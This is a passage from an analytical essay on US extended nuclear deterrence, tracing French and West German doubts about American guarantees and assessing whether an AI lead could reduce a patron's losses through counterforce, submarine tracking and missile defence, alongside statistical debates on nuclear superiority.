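The 50 percent figure also has a problem. A French president who destroyed Soviet cities would invite the destruction of France, which is why McNamara called such a strike "tantamount to suicide". The threat might be believable if Soviet troops were marching on Paris, but much less so if they had stopped at the Rhine.

Gallois went on to argue that nuclear weapons had made alliances obsolete, because no country would risk destruction for another. The sociologist Raymond Aron attacked this claim in 1963, and de Gaulle never adopted it. Another general, André Beaufre, made the more moderate argument that an independent French force strengthened the alliance by giving Moscow a second government to worry about. NATO accepted much the same idea in 1974, when it declared that the British and French forces contributed to the alliance's overall deterrence.

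### France had started before de Gaulle

The dates complicate the simple story, because French work on a bomb began under the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that de Gaulle replaced. Pierre Mendès France's government allowed secret preparations at the end of 1954, although historians disagree about how firm his decision was. Guy Mollet's government sped them up after the Suez crisis. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard, one of the regime's last prime ministers, ordered a test for early 1960. De Gaulle kept the date, and France exploded its first device in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

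In 1954 the Soviet Union could barely reach the United States, so American fear for New York cannot explain why France started its nuclear programme. France had other reasons. It had just lost a war in Indochina, after the Americans declined to rescue its garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Britain already had the bomb, and West Germany was about to rearm. Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome* adds a reason that became important later. French planners had once counted on falling back to North Africa if they lost a war in Europe, and with the empire gone, nuclear deterrence became the last resort.

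Much of what de Gaulle told Kennedy in June 1961 was frankly about national pride and had nothing to do with the nuclear balance. He said that France had recovered some ambition as a nation and that the French would not obey a government that was not responsible for their defence. He even thought that foreign command had contributed to the state of mind of the generals who had revolted against him that spring. No improvement in America's tolerable risk would have met these complaints.

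France would probably have built a bomb even if the United States had remained invulnerable, but American vulnerability gave de Gaulle a military argument for a large and costly force and made it persuasive to people who did not share his ambitions for France. The Greek politicians who complained about Herter had no bomb programme to defend. In talks with McNamara published by the National Security Archive, one official thought that a NATO nuclear force might satisfy both allies who wanted prestige and allies who feared "the remote risk of America standing aside". France had both motives, so it is hard to say how much the fear mattered.

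### West Germany shared the doubt

West Germany had more to fear than France, since a war would begin on its soil. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister secretly discussed joint work on nuclear weapons with his French and Italian counterparts, until de Gaulle ended the project. But West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it depended on the Western allies to protect Berlin. Even de Gaulle told Kennedy that a German bomb would do more harm than good.

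West Germany asked for a say in American nuclear plans. In the Schneider interview, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer once told Kennedy in a meeting that he had often heard about the American nuclear weapons in his country but had never seen them. Kennedy promised that McNamara would brief him on the plans for using them. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1962), from Athens, dealt with procedures for the role of nuclear weapons and announced that the United States would commit Polaris submarines to the alliance. After a plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet failed, the allies set up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* traces this history through the original documents. German crews also trained to deliver American nuclear bombs.

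These arrangements gave West German officials more knowledge of American plans and a chance to object to them, but not the power to fire a nuclear weapon or to make an American president fire one. The roughly 250,000 American troops in the country also made it hard for Washington to stay out of a war. When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, it made its signature conditional on continued American protection (Rühle 2026, *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*). Kennedy had also offered de Gaulle the same promise of consultation that Eisenhower had made to Britain. De Gaulle welcomed it but went ahead with France's own nuclear force.

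The comparison suggests that an ally's doubts do not determine its policy. France and West Germany faced the same adversary and relied on the same patron, but France was freer to build its own bomb and less interested in sharing another country's. West Germany had few alternatives, and a government in that position may accept a guarantee it only half believes, so its acceptance does not show that consultation removed its doubts.

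### Kissinger in Brussels

Eventually, people who had given the guarantee came to doubt it too. By 1979 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear forces. That September Henry Kissinger, secretary of state until 1977, told a conference in Brussels that Europeans should stop asking for strategic assurances that Americans "cannot possibly mean". If Americans did mean them, he said, they should not want to carry them out, because doing so would risk destroying civilisation. He admitted that he had offered such assurances himself. As a remedy, he proposed rebuilding the American ability to attack Soviet forces and strengthening the nuclear weapons in Europe.

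McGeorge Bundy answered him the same month. Bundy agreed that nobody could know that a major war in Europe would become a nuclear war between the superpowers, but he thought that being unable to rule it out was enough to deter Moscow. This is close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and it is better at deterring an adversary than at reassuring an ally, because the war would be fought where the ally lives.

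In December NATO decided to deploy in western Europe 572 new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory. The allies had been discussing the plan since before Kissinger spoke, so it was not simply a reply to him. The missiles were meant to make it harder for Moscow to believe that it could fight a nuclear war in Europe without being hit at home, but they did nothing to protect American cities.

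Rühle, who spent more than thirty years on NATO's staff, thinks the question about New York was always badly framed, because any president asked whether he would trade one of his own cities for an ally's would have to say no. In his view, the United States has only ever promised not to rule out a nuclear response, and the health of the whole relationship makes that promise believable. This fairly describes what the treaties and declarations say, but it would not have satisfied de Gaulle. He understood that the Americans had ruled nothing out, and he wanted to know what they would do.

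### When the patron becomes safer

France watched its patron become more vulnerable, whereas an AI lead would make a patron less so. If the formula is right, belief in the patron's guarantees should return in the reverse of the order in which it was lost, with most of the gain coming when the patron was close to a disarming lead. Cutting L from 100 to 50 would raise tolerable risk only from 4 to 8 percent, while cutting it from 20 to 4 would raise it from 20 percent to the cap. A patron that could intercept half of its adversary's warheads would therefore still face de Gaulle's question, because each side could still "kill the other".

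The closest precedent for such a patron is the United States before the mid-1950s. West Germany found its guarantee believable enough to rearm without nuclear weapons. But in the same period France began its bomb programme, and Washington forced Britain and France, its two main allies, to withdraw from Suez. Being nearly invulnerable made it safer for the United States to defend its allies against the Soviet Union, but did not make it share their other aims. When Kennedy later explained why America would fight for Europe, he cited the value of Europe's resources and manpower. A patron with enough capable machines might value those differently.

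The change would also be harder for an ally to see. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, and Europeans didn't need a secret briefing to understand what the rocket that launched it could do. If the United States learned to find Russian submarines with AI, it would want to hide this so that Russia didn't change how it operated them. Allies would then have to trust the United States' claim that it was now safer, as well as its promise to fight.

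There is also little reason to expect an ally that had already armed itself to disarm. France kept its nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. It returned to NATO's integrated command in 2009, but it has never joined the Nuclear Planning Group, and in 2026 it offered its European neighbours a larger part in its deterrent.

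## How much of the adversary's nuclear force would survive the patron's AI?

To judge how far AI could reduce L, the patron's loss in a nuclear war, an ally has to estimate how many of the adversary's warheads would still reach the patron's cities. A warhead gets there only if its launcher survives the patron's attack, the order to fire reaches the crew and the missile gets past the patron's defences. AI might help the patron at each of these points, but how much help the patron would need depends on the size of the adversary's arsenal.

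The Federation of American Scientists, whose public figures most analysts use, estimated in 2025 that Russia had about 1,700 long-range warheads ready for use, on some 330 land-based missiles, a dozen submarines and several dozen bombers. It estimated that China had about 600 warheads of all kinds. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China's deliverable force to double from about 350 warheads to 700 within a few years, and they cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put North Korea's total at about 50.

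| Adversary | Warheads | Share the patron must stop so that only 8 land | Share it must stop so that only 1 lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2025 | 50 | 84% | 98% |
| China, 2025 | 600 | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| China, 2035 (projected) | 1,500 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Russia, 2025 | 1,700 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Eight is the number of warheads that got through in the earlier example of a damage-limiting lead. The table somewhat overstates the difficulty of the patron's task against China and North Korea, because some of their warheads are on missiles that cannot reach the United States, but the differences between countries are still large. If the patron stopped 90 percent of Russia's warheads, an extraordinary feat, 170 would still land. That is more than the whole arsenal in the example, so the patron's tolerable risk would barely change. If it stopped 90 percent of North Korea's, five would land.

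### How many warheads are enough to deter

Robert McNamara thought deterrence required hundreds of surviving warheads. By the late 1960s he defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, even after a surprise attack on the United States. His department calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 74 million people and that 100 would kill about 37 million. Cutting the number of warheads by three-quarters would therefore only halve the deaths, which is why L in the earlier examples falls more slowly than the number of warheads.

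McGeorge Bundy thought such calculations had little to do with how political leaders think. In a 1969 article, he wrote that a decision that led to the loss of even one city would be a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history.

China acted for decades as though Bundy was right. Until the 2000s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, modelled an American first strike in a 2020 article in *International Security*. He found that China's ability to retaliate had always been far from assured, and concluded that China had set itself a low standard for effective deterrence. China relied on an American president doubting that he had found every missile. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a Japanese defence ministry institute,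 places this kind of view at the optimistic end of the debate. Optimists hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

Most academics who study the subject think it hardly matters whether the patron can destroy 90 percent of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10 percent would be devastating. Supporters of damage limitation, including most American governments, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described this split in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

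Bundy and the damage limiters may both be right, because they are describing different decisions. Bundy was describing a leader who knowingly gives up a city. To honor a guarantee, a president more often has to accept only a risk, and the risk he will tolerate rises as L falls. An ally should therefore care about large reductions in L, even if they fall well short of disarming the adversary.

### The leakage arithmetic

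Suppose the adversary has 100 launchers and the patron has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, five launchers survive. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The table gives this chance for other cases, with the average number of survivors in brackets.

| Launchers | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% | 99.9% |
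|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% (1) | 82% (0.2) | 98% (0.02) |
| 100 | 0.6% (5) | 37% (1) | 90% (0.1) |
| 400 | almost 0 (20) | 2% (4) | 67% (0.4) |

To have an even chance of destroying all 100 of the adversary's launchers, the patron would need a success rate of 99.3 percent against each. But if AI cut the patron's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the adversary would need ten times as many launchers to expect the same number to survive. That would be very expensive, so the adversary would probably look for cheaper ways to raise the failure rate again.

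Real failures would not be independent, either. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the patron's tracking works and the patron destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.999, and a 10 percent chance that the adversary has fooled the tracking and the patron destroys only half of them. About five launchers still survive on average, but the chance of complete success is now 81 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that about fifty launchers survive. AI might well make failures more correlated, because one system would probably process the data on every launcher, and a trick that fooled it in one place could fool it everywhere.

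By the earlier formula, this gamble is better for the patron than five certain survivors, because the first few warheads do the most harm. But nobody could tell the president whether the chance of failure was 10 percent or 40. The political scientist James Fearon raises this problem in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and Fearon doesn't see how even a very advanced AI could estimate the odds reliably without data from real tests. Simulations might help, but it would be hard to know whether they were accurate.

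Launch on warning creates another correlated failure. Under this policy, a government fires its missiles when its satellites and radars detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. If 60 of the 100 launchers are silos and the adversary has a one-in-four chance of firing in time, the patron has at least a one-in-four chance of facing 60 missiles, no matter how accurate its own weapons are.

Govind Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, believes an attacker's missiles could arrive before the adversary's leaders could order a launch. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) notes that missiles fired on flat trajectories from submarines could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess a warning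 and order a launch. But an adversary that expected such an attack could let lower-ranking commanders fire, though this would raise the risk of firing by mistake.

### Silos and parked aircraft

A patron already knows where the silos are, so AI adds little to finding them. Whether a silo survives depends on how close a warhead lands. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press 2017) argues that new technology has made arsenals much harder to hide and protect. Lieber and Press calculate that the chance of an American warhead destroying a hardened silo rose between 1985 and 2017 from 54 to 74 percent for land-based missiles and from 9 to 80 percent for submarine missiles. Two warheads that each had an 80 percent chance would together have a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo if their failures were independent. The paper concludes that the United States should improve its counterforce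 weapons further and avoid cutting its arsenal.

Most of that improvement came before modern AI. AI might make warheads more accurate still, which would let the patron use smaller ones. Pimpale suggests that a strike with very low-yield weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and a president might find such a strike easier to order.

The adversary can respond by building more silos. China had finished about 300 new ones by the end of 2022, according to the Pentagon, and it doesn't have to put a missile in each. If the patron could not tell which were empty, it would need 600 warheads to attack each silo twice, more than a third of the number the United States has deployed. An empty silo costs China much less than a missile. A policy of launching on warning costs even less, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

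Parked aircraft are the easiest targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked long-range bombers at several air bases. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst's remark that a $500 drone had destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. It adds that Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although Moscow had long claimed that a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response. The attack was good evidence that aircraft standing in the open are vulnerable, but it didn't test whether silos, hidden launchers or submarines are, because Ukraine attacked none of them. Russia could still have destroyed Ukraine that evening. Fearon cites the operation to suggest that a nuclear power could perhaps smuggle small warheads past a missile shield, as Ukraine smuggled drones past Russia's defences.

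### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. These are easy to destroy once found, so their crews depend on hiding and moving. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) identifies the main obstacle to counterforce as finding mobile launchers and submarines and tracking them long enough for a weapon to arrive.

Mobile launchers are hard to destroy partly because they can move before a weapon arrives. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the nearest weapon is 30 minutes away, the launcher could end up anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite last detected it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. That area would be a ninth as large if the weapon took only ten minutes, and four times as large if the launcher drove twice as fast. Hills and the road network would shrink these areas, but the patron would still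 have to watch each launcher continuously or use many warheads against it.

AI seems best suited to the problem of finding mobile missile launchers. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China displays its launchers at parades in Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a program to recognise them. Software that sorted the images and signals in seconds might reduce the area the patron had to search, and then attack, by orders of magnitude. A large constellation of radar satellites, which can image the ground through cloud and darkness, would supply more data.

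The countermeasures are surprisingly crude. Lalwani, drawing on work by the nuclear analyst Thomas MacDonald, mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles that look and move like launchers. If each launcher has nine convincing decoys, the patron has to track and perhaps attack ten times as many vehicles. In a crisis the adversary could also shoot down some of the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, although shooting down satellites would be provocative.

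AI could also help the adversary hide its nuclear forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued for years that AI may be better at deception than at detection. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks described "fog of war machines", automated planners that would feed confusing data to an opponent's sensors. Their operators could also add signs of fakery to genuine signals, so that the opponent would dismiss real launchers as decoys. RAND took up the idea in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a report by seven researchers including Geist. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes hypothetical software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and the timing of satellite passes, and occasionally reveal a real unit to add confusion.

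The RAND researchers also note that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard. No known method is sure to solve large NP-hard problems exactly in a reasonable time, and faster computers help only a little. Fearon reports that Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, concludes from this that no AI could make a disarming strike reliable. That seems too strong, and Winter-Levy says he might not go so far. Planning the best delivery route is also NP-hard, and delivery companies manage well enough with good approximations. But a good approximation that lost track of one launcher in twenty would leave five out of a hundred intact, and an adversary skilled at hiding would try to make the problem as hard as possible.

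### Submarines

Missile submarines are the best reason to doubt that anyone could disarm Russia. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, so failing to find one could ruin the attack. The patron would have to search tens of millions of square miles of sea. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, bending and scattering on the way. Submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided because neither crew heard the other.

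AI might pick out a submarine's faint signal by combining sonar with other clues. A steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect at the surface. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites, and says lasers could detect even a motionless submarine within 200 metres of the surface, although only in clear weather. Since satellites would find a submarine only now and then, underwater drones would have to follow it.

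Physics limits most of these methods. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would find it only about ten times further away. Drones have short endurance and can't easily communicate underwater without revealing their position. To cover even part of an ocean, the patron would need an enormous number of them, some in waters near Russia or China, where the adversary could sabotage them and where its submarines could mostly stay. The submarines' crews could also create false targets cheaply by playing recordings of submarines through loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China in Qinghai Lake, where no foreign navy could reach them.

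A sudden scientific advance could change this. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old rate. The United States would not yet have put to sea the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, and the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when those submarines retire.

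They present this as a supposition and don't predict whether or when it will happen, but they describe one way it could. Superconductors make very sensitive magnetic detectors but need extreme cold. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for materials that would work at higher temperatures, though no breakthrough has been confirmed. Even with such a material, somebody would have to build the detectors and put them in the right seas. The example is also awkward for a patron because it concerns American submarines, and if the knowledge spread, the United States would lose its own best protection.

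From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale thinks that by the 1980s the navy could track almost all of those that carried long-range missiles. Winter-Levy, citing research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, agrees that the navy did better than most people realise but says that it never came close to making a disarming strike possible. He also cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. China's missile submarines are probably easier to find than Russia's at present, since they are few and relatively noisy.

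### Command and communications

A patron might also try to stop the adversary from ordering retaliation. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, and other large nuclear powers have similar networks. AI could help track mobile headquarters or, more plausibly, break into computers. Pimpale points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. He considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but thinks an attacker might use such vulnerabilities to delay warnings or make leaders doubt them.

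The adversary could disconnect its most important systems from outside networks, as nuclear powers have largely done already. Fearon suggests going further and using printed tables of random codes, which would cost very little. He adds that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the patron would still have to destroy the weapons before the adversary restored contact. The patron also could not test its malware on the real network, because the adversary might discover it and think a war was starting. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers think AI could also reduce the attacker's present advantage in computer warfare by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws.

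Cutting off an adversary's command, even completely, may make retaliation slower or less organised, but the patron could not rely on it to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if Britain no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders.

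### Interception and its price

With missile defence, the patron would not have to destroy every missile in its attack. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors that can protect it against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If five single-warhead missiles survive the attack and the patron fires four interceptors at each, it has an 81 percent chance of stopping all five, assuming the interceptors fail independently. But if each missile also releases nine decoys that the patron cannot tell from warheads, there are 50 objects to hit with 44 interceptors, and two or three of the warheads would land on average.

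AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn the difference from examples, and the adversary decides what its missile tests reveal. A patron could instead buy so many interceptors that decoys no longer mattered. Pimpale's longer essay describes a system with about 100,000 of them in orbit. The patron would need a very large number because most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment.

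Price is central to Pimpale's case. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this ratio by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. If interceptors cost $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the patron could outbuild the adversary. The same savings would apply to satellites and underwater drones. He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s, and his argument does not assume better robots.

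The mechanism is plausible, but his numbers don't quite support it. He predicts that costs could fall tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his illustration requires a hundredfold fall. He also cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI eliminated both, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut production spending by at least two thirds.

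Pimpale replies in part that production costs include much engineering, and that components are overpriced. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he says the price is high largely because manufacturers sell so few. An order for 100,000 interceptors would spread the design costs over many units even without AI, leaving less for AI to save.

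He also assumes that the adversary's costs stay the same, but China has advanced AI of its own, and Pimpale expects even Russia to use freely available models a few years behind the best. If the patron cut the price of an interceptor tenfold, to $1 million, and the adversary cut the price of a missile threefold, to about $330,000, a missile would still cost only about a third as much as an interceptor. The adversary could also use weapons that interceptors in space can't stop. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would approach a coastal city underwater.

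### Could the adversary adapt in time?

Most of these countermeasures assume that the adversary has time to use them. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast a threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the adversary's force may be unusually vulnerable for a period. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that superintelligent AI could create such a period of vulnerability.

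China's new missile silos suggest that two to five years may be long enough for an adversary to respond. The first public reports of the silo fields appeared in 2021, and the Pentagon thought China had completed them the following year. Netting and decoys would take less time. The patron would have to launch thousands of satellites and put drones in the sea, which the adversary would almost certainly notice. AI would speed up the patron's design work more than its manufacturing or testing, and Pimpale himself expects the need for experiments to eventually slow the research.

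The Soviet navy adapted much more slowly. It took until the 1980s to make its submarines quiet, partly because it did not know how well the Americans could hear them. A patron could recreate that situation by using AI to analyse data it already collects. The adversary would see no new satellites and might keep driving its launchers along the same roads. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. A secret advance in software is therefore the main way a patron might gain a large advantage before the adversary responds.

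But secrecy would not remove the president's doubts. Lalwani asks whether the president would believe an official who said an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Acting on the claim might mean launching hundreds of warheads, and he would have to trust that the program had missed no hiding places.

A patron defending an ally would also have to strike at a worse time. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would have the best chance in peacetime, without warning, when most mobile launchers are in their garages and most submarines are in port. But a president would have to honor a guarantee during a crisis or a war, after the adversary had sent its launchers into the forests and its submarines to sea. An attack that might stop 99 percent of the warheads in peacetime might stop far fewer by then.

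Against North Korea, a damage-limiting lead is plausible even in a crisis. North Korea has paraded only a dozen or so launchers for its longest-range missiles at a time, has little ability to attack satellites, and has poor submarines. If five warheads landed, L might be about 15 on the earlier scale, and the patron's tolerable risk would be 30 percent. Against Russia, and probably against China by the 2030s, an allied government should assume that L stays close to 100 and tolerable risk stays close to 4.5 percent, barely higher than with no lead.

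## Does nuclear superiority make a guarantee more believable?

If an AI lead did reduce L, the formula implies that the patron would run more risk for its allies and that its promises would be easier to believe. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether nuclear-armed states behave this way. The debate is mostly about nuclear superiority, which means having a force that would leave the adversary markedly worse off in a nuclear war. But tests of the idea usually just count each side's warheads. An AI lead would reduce the number of warheads that arrived without changing those counts, so an allied government can't apply the published results directly.

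### Two theories of what an advantage buys

Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) makes the best-known case for superiority. Kroenig starts from brinkmanship, which Powell modelled as a contest in risk-taking, and adds that the state with less to lose from a nuclear war can hold out longer.

Some officials who have had to make guarantees work hold similar views. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider that the core of extended deterrence is being able to "substantially limit the damage" that Russia or China could do to the United States and the ally. He calls such capabilities the hardware of a guarantee and the political side the software. In 2025 he thought allies doubted only the software. The two overlap, since a president's willingness to fight depends partly on how many cities he expects to lose. But a better missile shield won't do much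 to reassure an ally that thinks the president dislikes it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis took the opposite view in his 1979 article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*. According to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, his later book on the "nuclear revolution" argues that once the loser of a nuclear war can still devastate the winner, both would regret having fought, and it makes little sense to speak of winning.

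The formula shows why he might be right. Suppose the patron would lose 100 in a nuclear war and will accept a 4.5 percent risk of one. The adversary would also lose 100, but it cares slightly more about the outcome and will accept a 6 percent risk. If the patron builds enough extra warheads to raise the adversary's loss to 120, the risk the adversary will accept falls to 5 percent, which is still more than the patron will accept. The patron's own limit stays at 4.5 percent because its cities are as exposed as before. Being able to do more damage to the adversary therefore does little for a guarantee unless the patron also reduces the damage it would suffer itself.

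Kroenig could answer that a larger arsenal does protect the patron, because it can destroy more of the adversary's weapons before they are launched. That is true against a small or badly protected force, but even people who want more warheads seem to concede Jervis's point when the adversary's force is large. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official writing in *Defense Dossier* (2026), wants the United States to double its deployed long-range warheads by loading spare ones onto existing missiles and bombers. But he also says that Russia, China and North Korea could not be defeated without unacceptable losses once they had used nuclear weapons on a large scale.

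The political scientist Charles Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter applied Jervis's reasoning to China in a 2016 article in *International Security*. They argued that the United States should stop trying to limit the damage China could do, because China could expand and hide its nuclear force faster than the United States could learn to destroy it. Even a partly successful effort would do little more to protect allies, since a president would still expect terrible losses. The effort would also alarm Beijing and give both governments reasons to strike early in a crisis.

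China's new silos have since supported their technical forecast. An AI lead could overturn that forecast. If it did so thoroughly, losses would no longer be terrible, and the argument about allies would weaken too. The danger in a crisis would remain and might grow.

### What happened in past nuclear crises

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He split each crisis into pairs of opponents and counted every pair twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. He counted a state as winning if it achieved its main goals. States with more warheads than their opponents won 54 percent of the time, and states with fewer won about 15 percent. He also found some evidence that political stakes matter.

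The 52 observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 26 pairs. Several of those pairs came from the same crisis, so their outcomes were hardly independent. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins and colleagues) reanalysed the data and called the result "extremely unrobust". The result depended heavily on how Kroenig had coded the cases and on the statistical model he chose. The reanalysis found that states with an assured second-strike force were more likely to win, but did not find enough evidence that states with more warheads were.

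If they are right, an allied government should care less about who has more warheads and more about whose weapons would survive an attack, which an AI lead might change. An adversary that could no longer count on its submarines might lose an advantage in crises that it had kept even with fewer warheads. This is an extrapolation, because the record contains no crises in which one side had lost a second-strike force it once had.

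Abby Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, asked whether the size of the advantage matters. Against a state with 10 warheads, a state with 11 and a state with 10,000 would both count as superior, which seems a poor way to measure superiority. According to Sukin's summary of the research, *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), they tried every possible threshold for a lopsided crisis, such as one side having at least two or three times as many weapons as the other. At each threshold, they dropped the more evenly matched crises and compared how often the stronger and weaker states achieved their goals.

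When a single extra warhead counted as superiority, the stronger state did better in crises, as Kroenig had found. That advantage disappeared when the analysis was limited to crises in which one side had at least twice as many warheads as the other. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the weaker state deterred its opponent 82 percent of the time. At 50 to 1, the stronger state failed every time, with one arguable exception.

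These percentages come from very few crises. If there were 11 at some threshold and the weaker state succeeded in nine, its success rate would be 82 percent. Recoding two of those successes as failures would lower it to 64 percent. But Fanlo and Sukin tried six ways of coding the outcomes, and large advantages didn't help under any of them. This strengthens the case that lopsided superiority has not reliably won crises, but it doesn't show that superiority causes failure.

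Sukin also overstates the American advantage over China, putting the American arsenal in 2023 at almost 18 times the size of China's. Her figure for China's growth that year implies about 410 Chinese weapons, and the official American stockpile, which Mark Schneider cites, was 3,748, about nine times as many. With more than 600 Chinese weapons, the ratio is about six. If China reaches 1,500, the ratio will fall to about two and a half. The United States has no superiority over Russia by this kind of count, since the American commander responsible for nuclear forces put Russia's total at 4,600 in 2026.

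Counting cases may be the wrong approach. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* objects that crises are not interchangeable, and that at least one came down to a single person's judgment about whether to use a nuclear weapon. An earlier Stimson Center column says that the debate depends on a handful of crises in which leaders took serious risks, and that Congo and Angola, both in Kroenig's data, were not among them. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) is more sympathetic, explaining that the studies disagree because nuclear crises work in different ways, so the average changes with the mix of cases. Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) also describes the statistical findings as conflicting.

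### The threats that nobody has to carry out

Even a perfect list of crises would be misleading, because the most effective threats may never lead to a crisis. Suppose a strong state and a weak state have 100 disputes. The weak state quietly gives way in 80. The other 20 become crises because the weak state cares intensely about what is at stake, and the strong state wins only six of them. A database of crises would show the strong state succeeding 30 percent of the time, although it got its way in 86 of the 100 disputes.

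To explain their result, Fanlo and Sukin argue that a vastly weaker state normally gives in before a crisis begins, because it risks annihilation in a nuclear war. It holds out only if backing down would also threaten its existence, and a state in that position will run enormous risks. Superiority could therefore still be very useful in disputes that went unrecorded because they ended before becoming crises.

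Kroenig writes that his result survives a correction for how states get into crises. But such corrections require assumptions about how states would have acted in crises that never occurred. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) think that most studies still handle this problem badly, and that both believers in nuclear coercion and sceptics have therefore drawn conclusions their evidence doesn't support. Glaser also co-wrote the article on China, so he is criticising some people who agree with him.

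One way to look for the missing cases is to check who starts crises. If superiority frightened adversaries, they should start fewer crises against states that have it. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises (2023)*, in the *Journal of Peace Research*, reports no such effect. This matters more to an ally than most of the other statistics do, because a guarantee is supposed to stop the adversary from starting a crisis. The finding still leaves out disputes in which the adversary quietly complied with a demand.

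### Protecting an ally is different from coercing an enemy

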